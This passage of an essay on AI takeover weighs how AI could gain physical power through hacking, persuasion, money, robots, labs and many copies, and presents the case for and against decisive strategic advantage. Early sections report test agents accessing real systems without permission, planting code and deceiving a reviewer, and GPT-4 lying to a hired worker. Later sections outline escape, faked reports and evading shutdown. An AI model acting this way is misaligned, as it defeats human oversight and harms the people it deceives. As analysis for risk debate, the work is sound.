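To act through other computers, a system needs a network connection and either permission or a way to gain access without it. With permission, AI agents can already do a good deal of office work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent in a year, within six points of human performance.

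In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents being tested also reached real outside systems without permission. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and that it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

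The second incident occurred during a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person who reviewed it, but the reviewer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity had begun three days earlier.

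AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, it had also set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed there was no permitted solution. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

These incidents show that present-day systems can affect computers and people far outside the organisation that runs them. They are weak evidence about whether such systems could keep control for long, because the agents were running on computers that belonged to OpenAI and AISI, which could switch them off. Keeping control of a computer while its owner tries to get it back is harder than breaking in. In December 2015, human hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews drove to the substations and restored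 the power by hand within hours.

That defence works only if somebody notices the intruder. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An intruder that does nothing conspicuous may keep its access for a long time, but it also gets less done.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

An AI without a body might persuade people to do physical tasks for it. When GPT-4 was the leading model, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expected AI to be bad at such persuasion. In a reply to readers of his newsletter Understanding AI, he argued that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person.

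Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and humans persuade people through text. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect of persuasion by comparing the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

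| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

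The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters matched the AI exactly, but only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

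So the AI may not have argued any better than the debaters, sentence for sentence. Much of its advantage was speed, which for a hiker would count as physical capability. The line between physical capability and intelligence is less clear here, because finding 37 relevant claims in that time also requires quick thinking.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed to raise real money against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the unpolitical chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

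Most of these effects had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

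An AI recruiting someone to work for it would need much more from them than 21 pence. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation, the cause was respectable, and giving carried no risk. Someone who secretly runs a machine for a year may have to lie to their family and continue despite doubts. The AI could talk to this person every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow. Lee also points out that a company would probably tell its staff to stop answering if they all started getting oddly specific questions from a stranger.

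The best evidence of loyalty to an AI comes from its regular users. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. *If Anyone Builds It* says the model had not been trying to build a following and had merely flattered people by reflex. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. But in February 2026 the company retired it from ChatGPT despite further protests from users, who could not prevent this because they did not own the servers.

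The same page gives two cases in which language models got people to turn up somewhere. In one, several models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The parade is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people ran the website that advertised it and had used AI to help write the listings. It does show that a crowd will gather without checking who or what wrote the invitation.

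### Money and hired hands

An AI system can hire people to do physical work, and they only need to believe that they will be paid. The system therefore needs money, a way to pay and someone willing to take the job. The law does not recognise an AI system as an owner, so a bank account has to belong to a person or a company, but an AI with the right key can spend cryptocurrency.

Getting initial funds may not be very hard. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Managing a business has proved harder. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers and paid people from Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves. The shop lost money. The model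 sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

When the two companies continued the experiment with newer models, the models mostly stopped losing money. But when *The Wall Street Journal* put a version in its newsroom late in 2025, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. A business that gives away its property this easily will soon be unable to pay workers. These were 2025 models, though, and the improvement from the first shop to its successors took less than a year.

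During safety tests of GPT-4 in 2023, researchers helped the model hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. Unlike the people who filled the shelves, this worker had not agreed to take part in an experiment. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

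A small job is easy to buy because the worker doesn't need to know what it is for. Taxi and delivery apps have worked this way for years, using software to direct millions of drivers who never meet a manager. The drivers follow its instructions because a company pays them, and that company can go to the police and the courts if someone steals a parcel. An AI without a company behind it could still hire a courier, but it would have more trouble renting a factory, because the landlord would want a signature and the bank would ask where the money came from. If a person or company fronted for it, many of these obstacles would disappear, but that partner could then take everything.

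### Robots that can find the doll

A system that controls robots could do some physical jobs without hiring people. Robots can move around well enough for commercial use. In a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain report that autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities, but that robots are not yet used commercially for most industrial and household tasks.

Stanford HAI's yearly survey puts robots' success rate at household tasks at 12 per cent. Its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) compares this with 77.3 per cent for AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12 per cent figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4 per cent of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, although Stanford HAI calls these "real household tasks". On RLBench,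 another simulation with simpler and more controlled tasks, the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time.

The low figure partly reflects the length of the chores. A robot that got each step right 90 per cent of the time and could not recover from mistakes would also complete a 20-step chore about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, found that success fell as tasks got longer. *X2Real* (2026) compared four general-purpose robot models and found that all did worse in unfamiliar conditions. One of them, DreamZero, completed only 4.85 per cent of tasks even in familiar conditions, though it scored 34 for partial progress. The models often got the early steps right but failed at the end, where the task needed precision.

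How much would a better mind help with this? *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) gives part of an answer, from a real robot. With π0.5, a well-known general-purpose robot model, the robot put a doll in a basket on all five attempts when the instruction named the doll. When the instruction described the doll only as something a child sleeps with, it failed all five times. The researchers also tried TiPToP, a rival system, and Pigey, which is their own:

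| Kind of task (20 attempts each) | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a named object | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Work out which object is meant | 0% | 90% | 100% |

Twenty attempts is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own system against others. Still, the gripper can't explain the drop from 95 per cent to zero, because three of the four objects were the same in both kinds of task, and π0.5 failed with those too once it had to work out which one was meant. Better understanding of what people mean removed that failure completely, but it would help less with a robot that understands the instruction and then drops the glass.

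Humanoid robots are also few and soon run out of power. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, and makers quoted running times from about two hours for a small model, Unitree's G1, to five hours for Figure 03. Factories had more than four million industrial robots by the end of 2024, but most of these are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a fixed set of movements. The humanoids that have done steady factory work have also repeated a narrow task. A person in the same job could deal with unexpected problems too, such as a spill. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of running time.

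### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. The paradox persists in some areas. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford survey, notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analog clocks got the time right on only half its attempts.

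Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it in absolute terms, so a machine has less to match. We misjudge the difficulty because walking across a room takes no conscious effort and algebra does.

A second explanation is that robots lack training data. People have written down a great many proofs and computer programs, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard each finger presses on a wet plate. If robots mainly lack data, enough practice, in simulation or by thousands of robots at once, might close the gap within years. If human dexterity instead depends on hundreds of millions of years of evolution in nerves, skin and muscle as well as brains, it could take much longer.

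If Anyone Builds It is optimistic about what robots can do, though not about the consequences, and says that software now seems to limit robots more than hardware does. There is good evidence for this. In 2024 a team at Stanford demonstrated Mobile ALOHA, a pair of fairly cheap arms on a wheeled base, which cooked a three-course Cantonese meal under a person's control. The hardware was therefore good enough for the cooking. A sufficiently clever AI could presumably do the same with those arms, though the person had a lifetime of experience handling pans.

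### Catching a ball without predicting it

Researchers in embodied cognition would say that the lifetime of handling pans was part of the cook's intelligence, because they hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Their examples include Clark's walking robot, whose legs do the work of a controller, and a fielder running to catch a high ball.

The fielder might seem to need the ball's speed and angle, and some quick physics. There is an easier way. Ignoring air resistance, suppose the ball moves horizontally at speed v and stays in the air for a time T. Its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). To someone standing at the landing point, the ratio of height to distance is

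½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

This ratio grows at a steady rate. If the fielder is too far forward, it grows faster and faster, and the ball will pass overhead. If the fielder is too far back, its growth slows. So the fielder can run in whichever direction keeps the growth steady, without knowing or calculating v, T or where the ball will land. Experiments suggest that people do something like this.

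The strongest form of embodied cognition is the view that nothing without a body can be intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with the gold medal in mathematics, unless mathematical ability doesn't count as intelligence. A weaker form is the view that physical skill requires physical practice, which fits the robot results well. But this doesn't mean the practice must take place in one body over 20 years. A human apprentice's skill can't be copied to other people, but when one robot learns to load a dishwasher, its owner can copy the skill to every robot of the same model overnight.

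### Novices at the bench

If Anyone Builds It presents a biology laboratory as the most worrying way for an AI to act on the physical world. It suggests that a superintelligence might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to such a laboratory, who would do the physical work using the AI's knowledge.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps people with no laboratory training. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters off. Nobody taught either group any technique, and participants had to work out which materials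 they needed. The main work was three consecutive tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus employed in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, so the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the much lower rates that occurred. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

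Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

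The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

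The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also tested only one version of this route. An AI looking for assistants would do better to hire trained technicians, who know how to use a pipette and would spot some of its mistakes. But the trial provided an equipped laboratory and left out buying materials, and a secret project would have to arrange both for itself. Trained technicians are also more likely than undergraduates to recognise a dangerous experiment and report it.

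In automated laboratories, robots do most of the handwork. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots to run, over six rounds, and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. After each round, the model received the results and chose the next reactions. Staff still had to prepare the chemicals and load the machines, and each round of experiments still took time to run. The system had good data, reliable equipment and a problem its owners wanted it to solve, and its success depended on access to a laboratory that people had spent years building.

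### Electricity, chips and spare parts

Whatever an AI does to the world, people keep the AI running. Its main needs are these:

| Need | Who supplies it now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Crews at power stations and on the grid, and their fuel suppliers | Robots that can run and mend a power supply |
| Chips | A few very specialised factories and their suppliers | A chip industry that runs without people |
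| Repair | Technicians who replace failed chips, cables and pumps | Robots that can do any job in a data centre |
| Robots | Factory workers, miners and truck drivers | Robots that can make more robots from raw materials |

The chips are probably the hardest to replace. According to Business Data Solutions, one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. It employs more than 80,000 people, about six times the number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Its suppliers are nearly as specialised. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip layers. An AI that took over a chip factory would also need to keep the factory's suppliers working.

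A large computing cluster can keep working for some time without repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them without much human help, mostly by restarting the work on other machines. Faults in a chip or its memory caused 220 of the interruptions. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would still work after seven years. But the pumps that cool them and the power station that supplies them would need maintenance much sooner.

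Taking over all this work would require far more robots. Suppose the industries that an AI needs employ 50 million people and each robot can do one person's job. Going from 13,000 robots to 50 million requires about 12 doublings, which would take 12 years if the number doubled every year, or three years if it doubled every three months. People would have to do most of the building during the early doublings, and today's robots couldn't do most of the jobs.

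An AI could also keep relying on people for as long as they kept coming to work. A power station's crew don't usually know which computers they supply, and would have no reason to stop unless somebody told them what the electricity was for.

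## Whether intelligence alone could give decisive power

An AI that depended on an unsuspecting power station crew would lose its electricity as soon as they found out. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a much stronger position, a "decisive strategic advantage", which means having technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. A system in that position would get its way even if everyone knew about it and tried to stop it.

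Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could gain this lead through what he calls cognitive superpowers. Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the two heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022:

- doing research on how to build better AI systems
- breaking into software all over the world
- manipulating people
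- making a great deal of money quickly
- planning better than people can, which includes never trying anything that people might detect and stop
- inventing weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can defeat armies

Yudkowsky and Soares think less than this might be enough. On If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI far better than people in only one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage, because small advantages compound quickly. Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, though smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies also helped them.

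The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, gives its first premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The other premises are about what such an AI would want and whether anyone has a workable plan to prevent the disaster. The book also tells the story of a takeover, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that it is only an example. The argument therefore has to work without the story. It has three steps:

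1. An AI system comes to far exceed people at strategy, invention and persuasion.
2. It turns this ability into money, computers, allies and machines before anyone stops it.
3. Its lead grows until no coalition can resist it.

Small disagreements about each step lead to a large disagreement about the whole argument. Someone who gives each step a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole argument 86 per cent, while someone who gives each step 70 per cent should give it 34 per cent.

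### A genius in the Stone Age

"Far exceeds people" could mean that the system exceeds each person or all people together. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of gaps in the argument, thinks people often confuse the two. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from his society's accumulated discoveries, as Henrich's account of culture also implies.

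Grace then asks what one extra genius adds to such a society. The hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project took several years to build the atomic bomb, even though they included John von Neumann, whose colleagues thought him almost inhumanly clever. If an AI is somewhat cleverer than a person, we should compare its likely output with one person's. Anyone who expects it to produce better weapons than a whole society is overestimating it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

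She allows for exceptions. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve a ten, even by working together. The first AI to solve a ten would overtake all of them at once, though it would be only slightly better than the best. A plan for taking over the world might be like this if success depends on one idea that nobody else has had. Carrying out the plan would probably be more of a large joint effort, like the Manhattan Project.

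Grace also responds to the objection that people are too alike for their careers to tell us much about superintelligence. She puts the best and worst chess players about 2,000 rating points apart. AI programs took about forty years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. But engines kept improving after that, and one can now beat grandmasters at blitz after starting without its queen. The wide human range is a reason to take evidence from people's careers seriously, but it doesn't show that an AI will stop at the top of that range.

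### Google without the meetings

In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a post on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón asks how little an AI would need to take over. Many stories of AI takeover rely on tiny self-copying machines, a system that rapidly redesigns itself, or superhuman manipulation. Ricón rules out all three, leaving the AI with speed, an excellent memory and very good planning. He also assumes that it is hostile, because he is asking only what it could do.

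Ricón then imagines a Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like and waste no time in meetings. They also think a hundred times faster than a normal person, so a year's thinking would take them less than four days. He believes such an organisation could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

This also bears on one of Grace's best objections. She rewrites the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations have goals that differ from ours, and they can do things no individual can. Yet few people expect a corporation to exterminate humanity, so she thinks the argument may prove too much. She grants that corporations could differ from AI in a relevant way, such as by being made of people and so being somewhat easier to rein in. Ricón's imaginary company lacks that restraint, because it has no employees who might quit or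 talk to a journalist.

Ricón is more sceptical about elaborate plots. He quotes a scenario in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy and, through a long chain of consequences, starts a civil war in Brazil. He doubts that any system could predict people that well. Even Hitler, a gifted speaker, succeeded partly because Germans were already angry about the outcome of the First World War. Ricón argues that no amount of skill would have persuaded them to devote themselves to making paperclips.

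Some people answer that we can't expect to foresee a superintelligence's plan. A beginner can be sure of losing to a strong Go program without knowing which moves it will play. Ricón accepts this for games and for software. In 2021, for example, security researchers found that attackers had built a working computer out of an old image format and used it to take over phones. But he thinks such surprises depend on systems that follow strict rules and that the attacker can simulate. A society isn't such a system, and we know a lot about the physics any plan must obey. He concludes that we can foresee the broad outline of a takeover, even if not the details.

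In Ricón's outline, the AI would first have to hack, bribe and impersonate people over the internet. It might set up a company under a false name and hire an assistant who never meets the founder. It could fill the company's internal chat with invented colleagues so that the real staff wouldn't wonder how so few people got so much done. Later it would need either continued human help or a large number of general-purpose robots. Ricón isn't sure that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error by experts on site.

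What a system can do depends as much on its surroundings as on its intelligence. Ricón points out that the same system could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and not much in seventeenth-century London. It needs a world where strangers can rent computers and do business without meeting. Even in our world, it could hide only on computers with enough memory to run it. GPT-3, a model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has, and Ricón expects more capable models to need more. He therefore thinks a few large data centres are the main places to defend.

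His reviewers were less confident. One pointed him to a simulation in which computers spread across as many as eight cities on three continents trained a large model together. Training took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as usual, a delay that would be acceptable for a system with time to spare. Ricón replied that owners of the expensive chips involved are probably more careful than the average home computer owner, which makes the chips harder to use without permission. Still, the owners of a badly secured cluster may not notice that someone else is using it.

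### What a system may touch

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the step from ability to resources. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes at length, splits intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. People can therefore limit the power of a very capable system by deciding what it has access to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

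The means of control that Velikov summarises in *AI as Normal Technology* include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong. They also include the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An AI that plans delivery routes, for instance, needs maps and addresses but not access to the company's bank account. If it turns out to be hostile, it can send the vans the wrong way but can't empty the account.

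In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls it deeply wrong to treat AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The incidents of July 2026, when agents under test accessed outside systems without permission, give this criticism some support. A restriction helps only if someone writes it correctly and the system can't get around it. But a human reviewer stopped the most serious of AISI's cases, the kind of ordinary check that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

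Commercial incentives are also a problem, because they encourage people to give AI systems more power. The route planner becomes more useful if it can pay for fuel, and more useful still if it can hire drivers. Each permission may be sensible by itself. Karnofsky expects people to connect AI systems to much of the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons, simply because it is profitable. But Grace argues that an employer who can't tell what goals an AI system has will have a reason to give an important job to someone else, even if the AI would do it a little better.

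Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments don't settle the second prediction, because none of them involved asking people to make a real sacrifice.

### People will have AI too

Grace thinks it is a mistake to compare an AI with an unaided person, because people will have AI tools too. An AI that made art by itself would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. The advantage of a system that pursues its own goals is therefore its lead over people using tools of similar quality.

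She expects this lead to be larger for small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, since few shoppers use a calculator for each item. The skill helps little when buying a house, because anyone will use a calculator for that. Planning a country's defence is more like buying a house, but resisting a cyberattack can require thousands of decisions a minute, and a person who has to approve each one will be too slow.

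In some contests, better tools on both sides may cancel out. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. This depends on both sides' systems doing what their users want. Karnofsky objects to the idea of a balance of power because the defenders' systems might cooperate with the attacker. All the AI systems would then be on one side, so the number each side started with would not matter.

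### Twenty-three doublings

The argument for a takeover depends on the idea that whoever is more intelligent will gain share of control even against someone who starts with far more. Grace knows of no reason to believe this in general. She distinguishes it from the idea that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later, which favours people because they start with nearly all of it.

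Whether the second idea is true may matter less than how fast any such gain would happen. Suppose an AI controls resources that produce A dollars a year and everyone else's produce W. If the ratio of A to W doubles every T years, the AI draws level after

t = T × log₂(W / A)

Suppose the AI starts with a business that produces $10 million a year, while the world economy produces roughly $100 trillion. W/A is then ten million, which is about 23 doublings.

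| The AI's share doubles every | Time to draw level | Time left once it reaches a thousandth of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 2 years | 10 months |
| Year | 23 years | 10 years |
| 23 years (about 3 per cent a year faster than everyone else) | over 500 years | 230 years |

A thousandth of the world economy is $100 billion a year, about as much as a small country produces, so someone would presumably have started to investigate by then. Governments would have ten months in the first row, and ten years in the second, to work out what was happening and agree on a response. The outcome could well be different, even though the AI has the same ability to keep growing in both.

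Nobody knows which row is realistic. A thousand per cent more thinking does not speed up the building of a chip factory by as much, and a business that doubled every month would soon run out of electricity, buildings and customers. But an AI might not need to match its opponents' resources, because a single new weapon could make them irrelevant, as Bostrom's list implies. Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project is a reason to doubt that one system could quickly invent and build such a weapon.

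### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks the danger could arise without superintelligence. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy, so once training is finished, its developer can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

His estimate uses figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when advanced AI might arrive. Training takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing that went into training could therefore run the system for

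10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 320 million years. That is enough for roughly 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the US armed forces, which it exceeds more than a hundredfold, and with the world's working-age population, of which it is 5 to 10 per cent. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

This 2022 estimate assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be about 30 million. If developers could train the system with 10^27 operations, that much computing would run only about 320,000 copies for a year. A breakthrough that required less computing for training would therefore produce a smaller initial population, although it would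 also be easier for others to repeat.

Karnofsky's argument treats intelligence as only one factor among several. The AI systems he describes think no better than people do, so their advantage comes from numbers, which are a resource, and the settlers had a similar advantage over the grizzlies. An AI still needs to be intelligent enough for its copies to do useful work, but beyond that point a thousand extra copies may help it more than a small gain in intelligence.

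People own the computers and can switch them off, which Karnofsky agrees would make things harder for the AI systems. But he thinks they could get property that was safe from shutdown, for example by persuading or threatening people into renting it for them. They might also fake their reports so that a company thought its servers were making money for it. At first, such a base would only have to become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

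He expects some warning signs but doesn't find them very reassuring. Signs of discontent usually come before a revolution, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also doesn't think that running only a few AI systems would be safe, because if most of the world's computers were available to rent, one escaped system could fill them with copies of itself.

All this assumes, as Karnofsky openly does, that people keep building AI systems which for some reason cooperate to overthrow humanity. Copies of a single system might do this, since they would have the same goals, but it is less clear why systems from rival companies would. Even copies that cooperated might all get stuck on the same idea, and they would still have to wait for experiments and deliveries.

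### Winning by ordinary competition

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any single mind will gain power by scheming. He expects instead that firms staffed entirely by AI will beat other firms by selling better products at lower prices. Unlike a human firm, an automated firm can make a thousand copies of an excellent manager.

Suppose automated firms start with 1 per cent of an economy and grow at 20 per cent a year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent. They would make up half of the economy after about 30 years. This would happen through customers choosing the cheaper product each time. Nobody would need to hide anything, and there would be no particular day to resist.

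Grace's account of wages suggests that this needn't give AI systems any power. They don't have to be paid to work, so the money goes to the people who own them. An AI that designs a profitable engine has no claim on the profits. Thirty years of such growth could make some shareholders enormously powerful and leave the AI with nothing. But the owners can control the firm only to the extent that they understand it. If no human can follow what the firm does or run it without the AI, the shareholders can still vote to replace the management, but they won't find anyone able to take over.

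*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself. Ricón argues that if a hostile AI could easily seize the world, so could an obedient one whose owner told it to. He therefore wants governments and companies to work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the protection of large data centres as well as on making AI safe. One of his reviewers compared this to making self-driving cars safer by raising the barriers along the road. Ricón agrees that it is usually better to fix the car, but barriers also stop drivers who mean to crash.

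### Killing everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. It was published by RAND, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They studied only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

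They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** There are over 12,000 warheads in the world. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would most likely survive.
- **Engineered disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
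- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. Some industrial gases are far more powerful, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the Earth uninhabitable.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out. It called the gases a true extinction threat, and so possibly a counterexample to the team's hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in using them. It also warned that an attacker might combine methods.

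The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is especially hard to meet alongside the others, because an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would lose its electricity. Ricón likewise expects that an AI that still needed people would at most threaten them with a plague. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

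Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it, and the AI could take billions of years to kill everyone. This is a good reply to the point that the last survivors would be hard to find, but it assumes that people would lose control, which the doubters dispute.

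The study's main limit is that it examined extinction, which is different from decisive power. By 1975 people had complete power over the grizzlies of the western United States, and nearly a thousand were still alive. An AI that controlled every army and power station could likewise have a decisive strategic advantage while letting everybody live. RAND's reassuring finding about nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence on whether an AI could get its way by threatening to use them. The study also considered only known dangers, so it can't rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of.

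### What each side assumes

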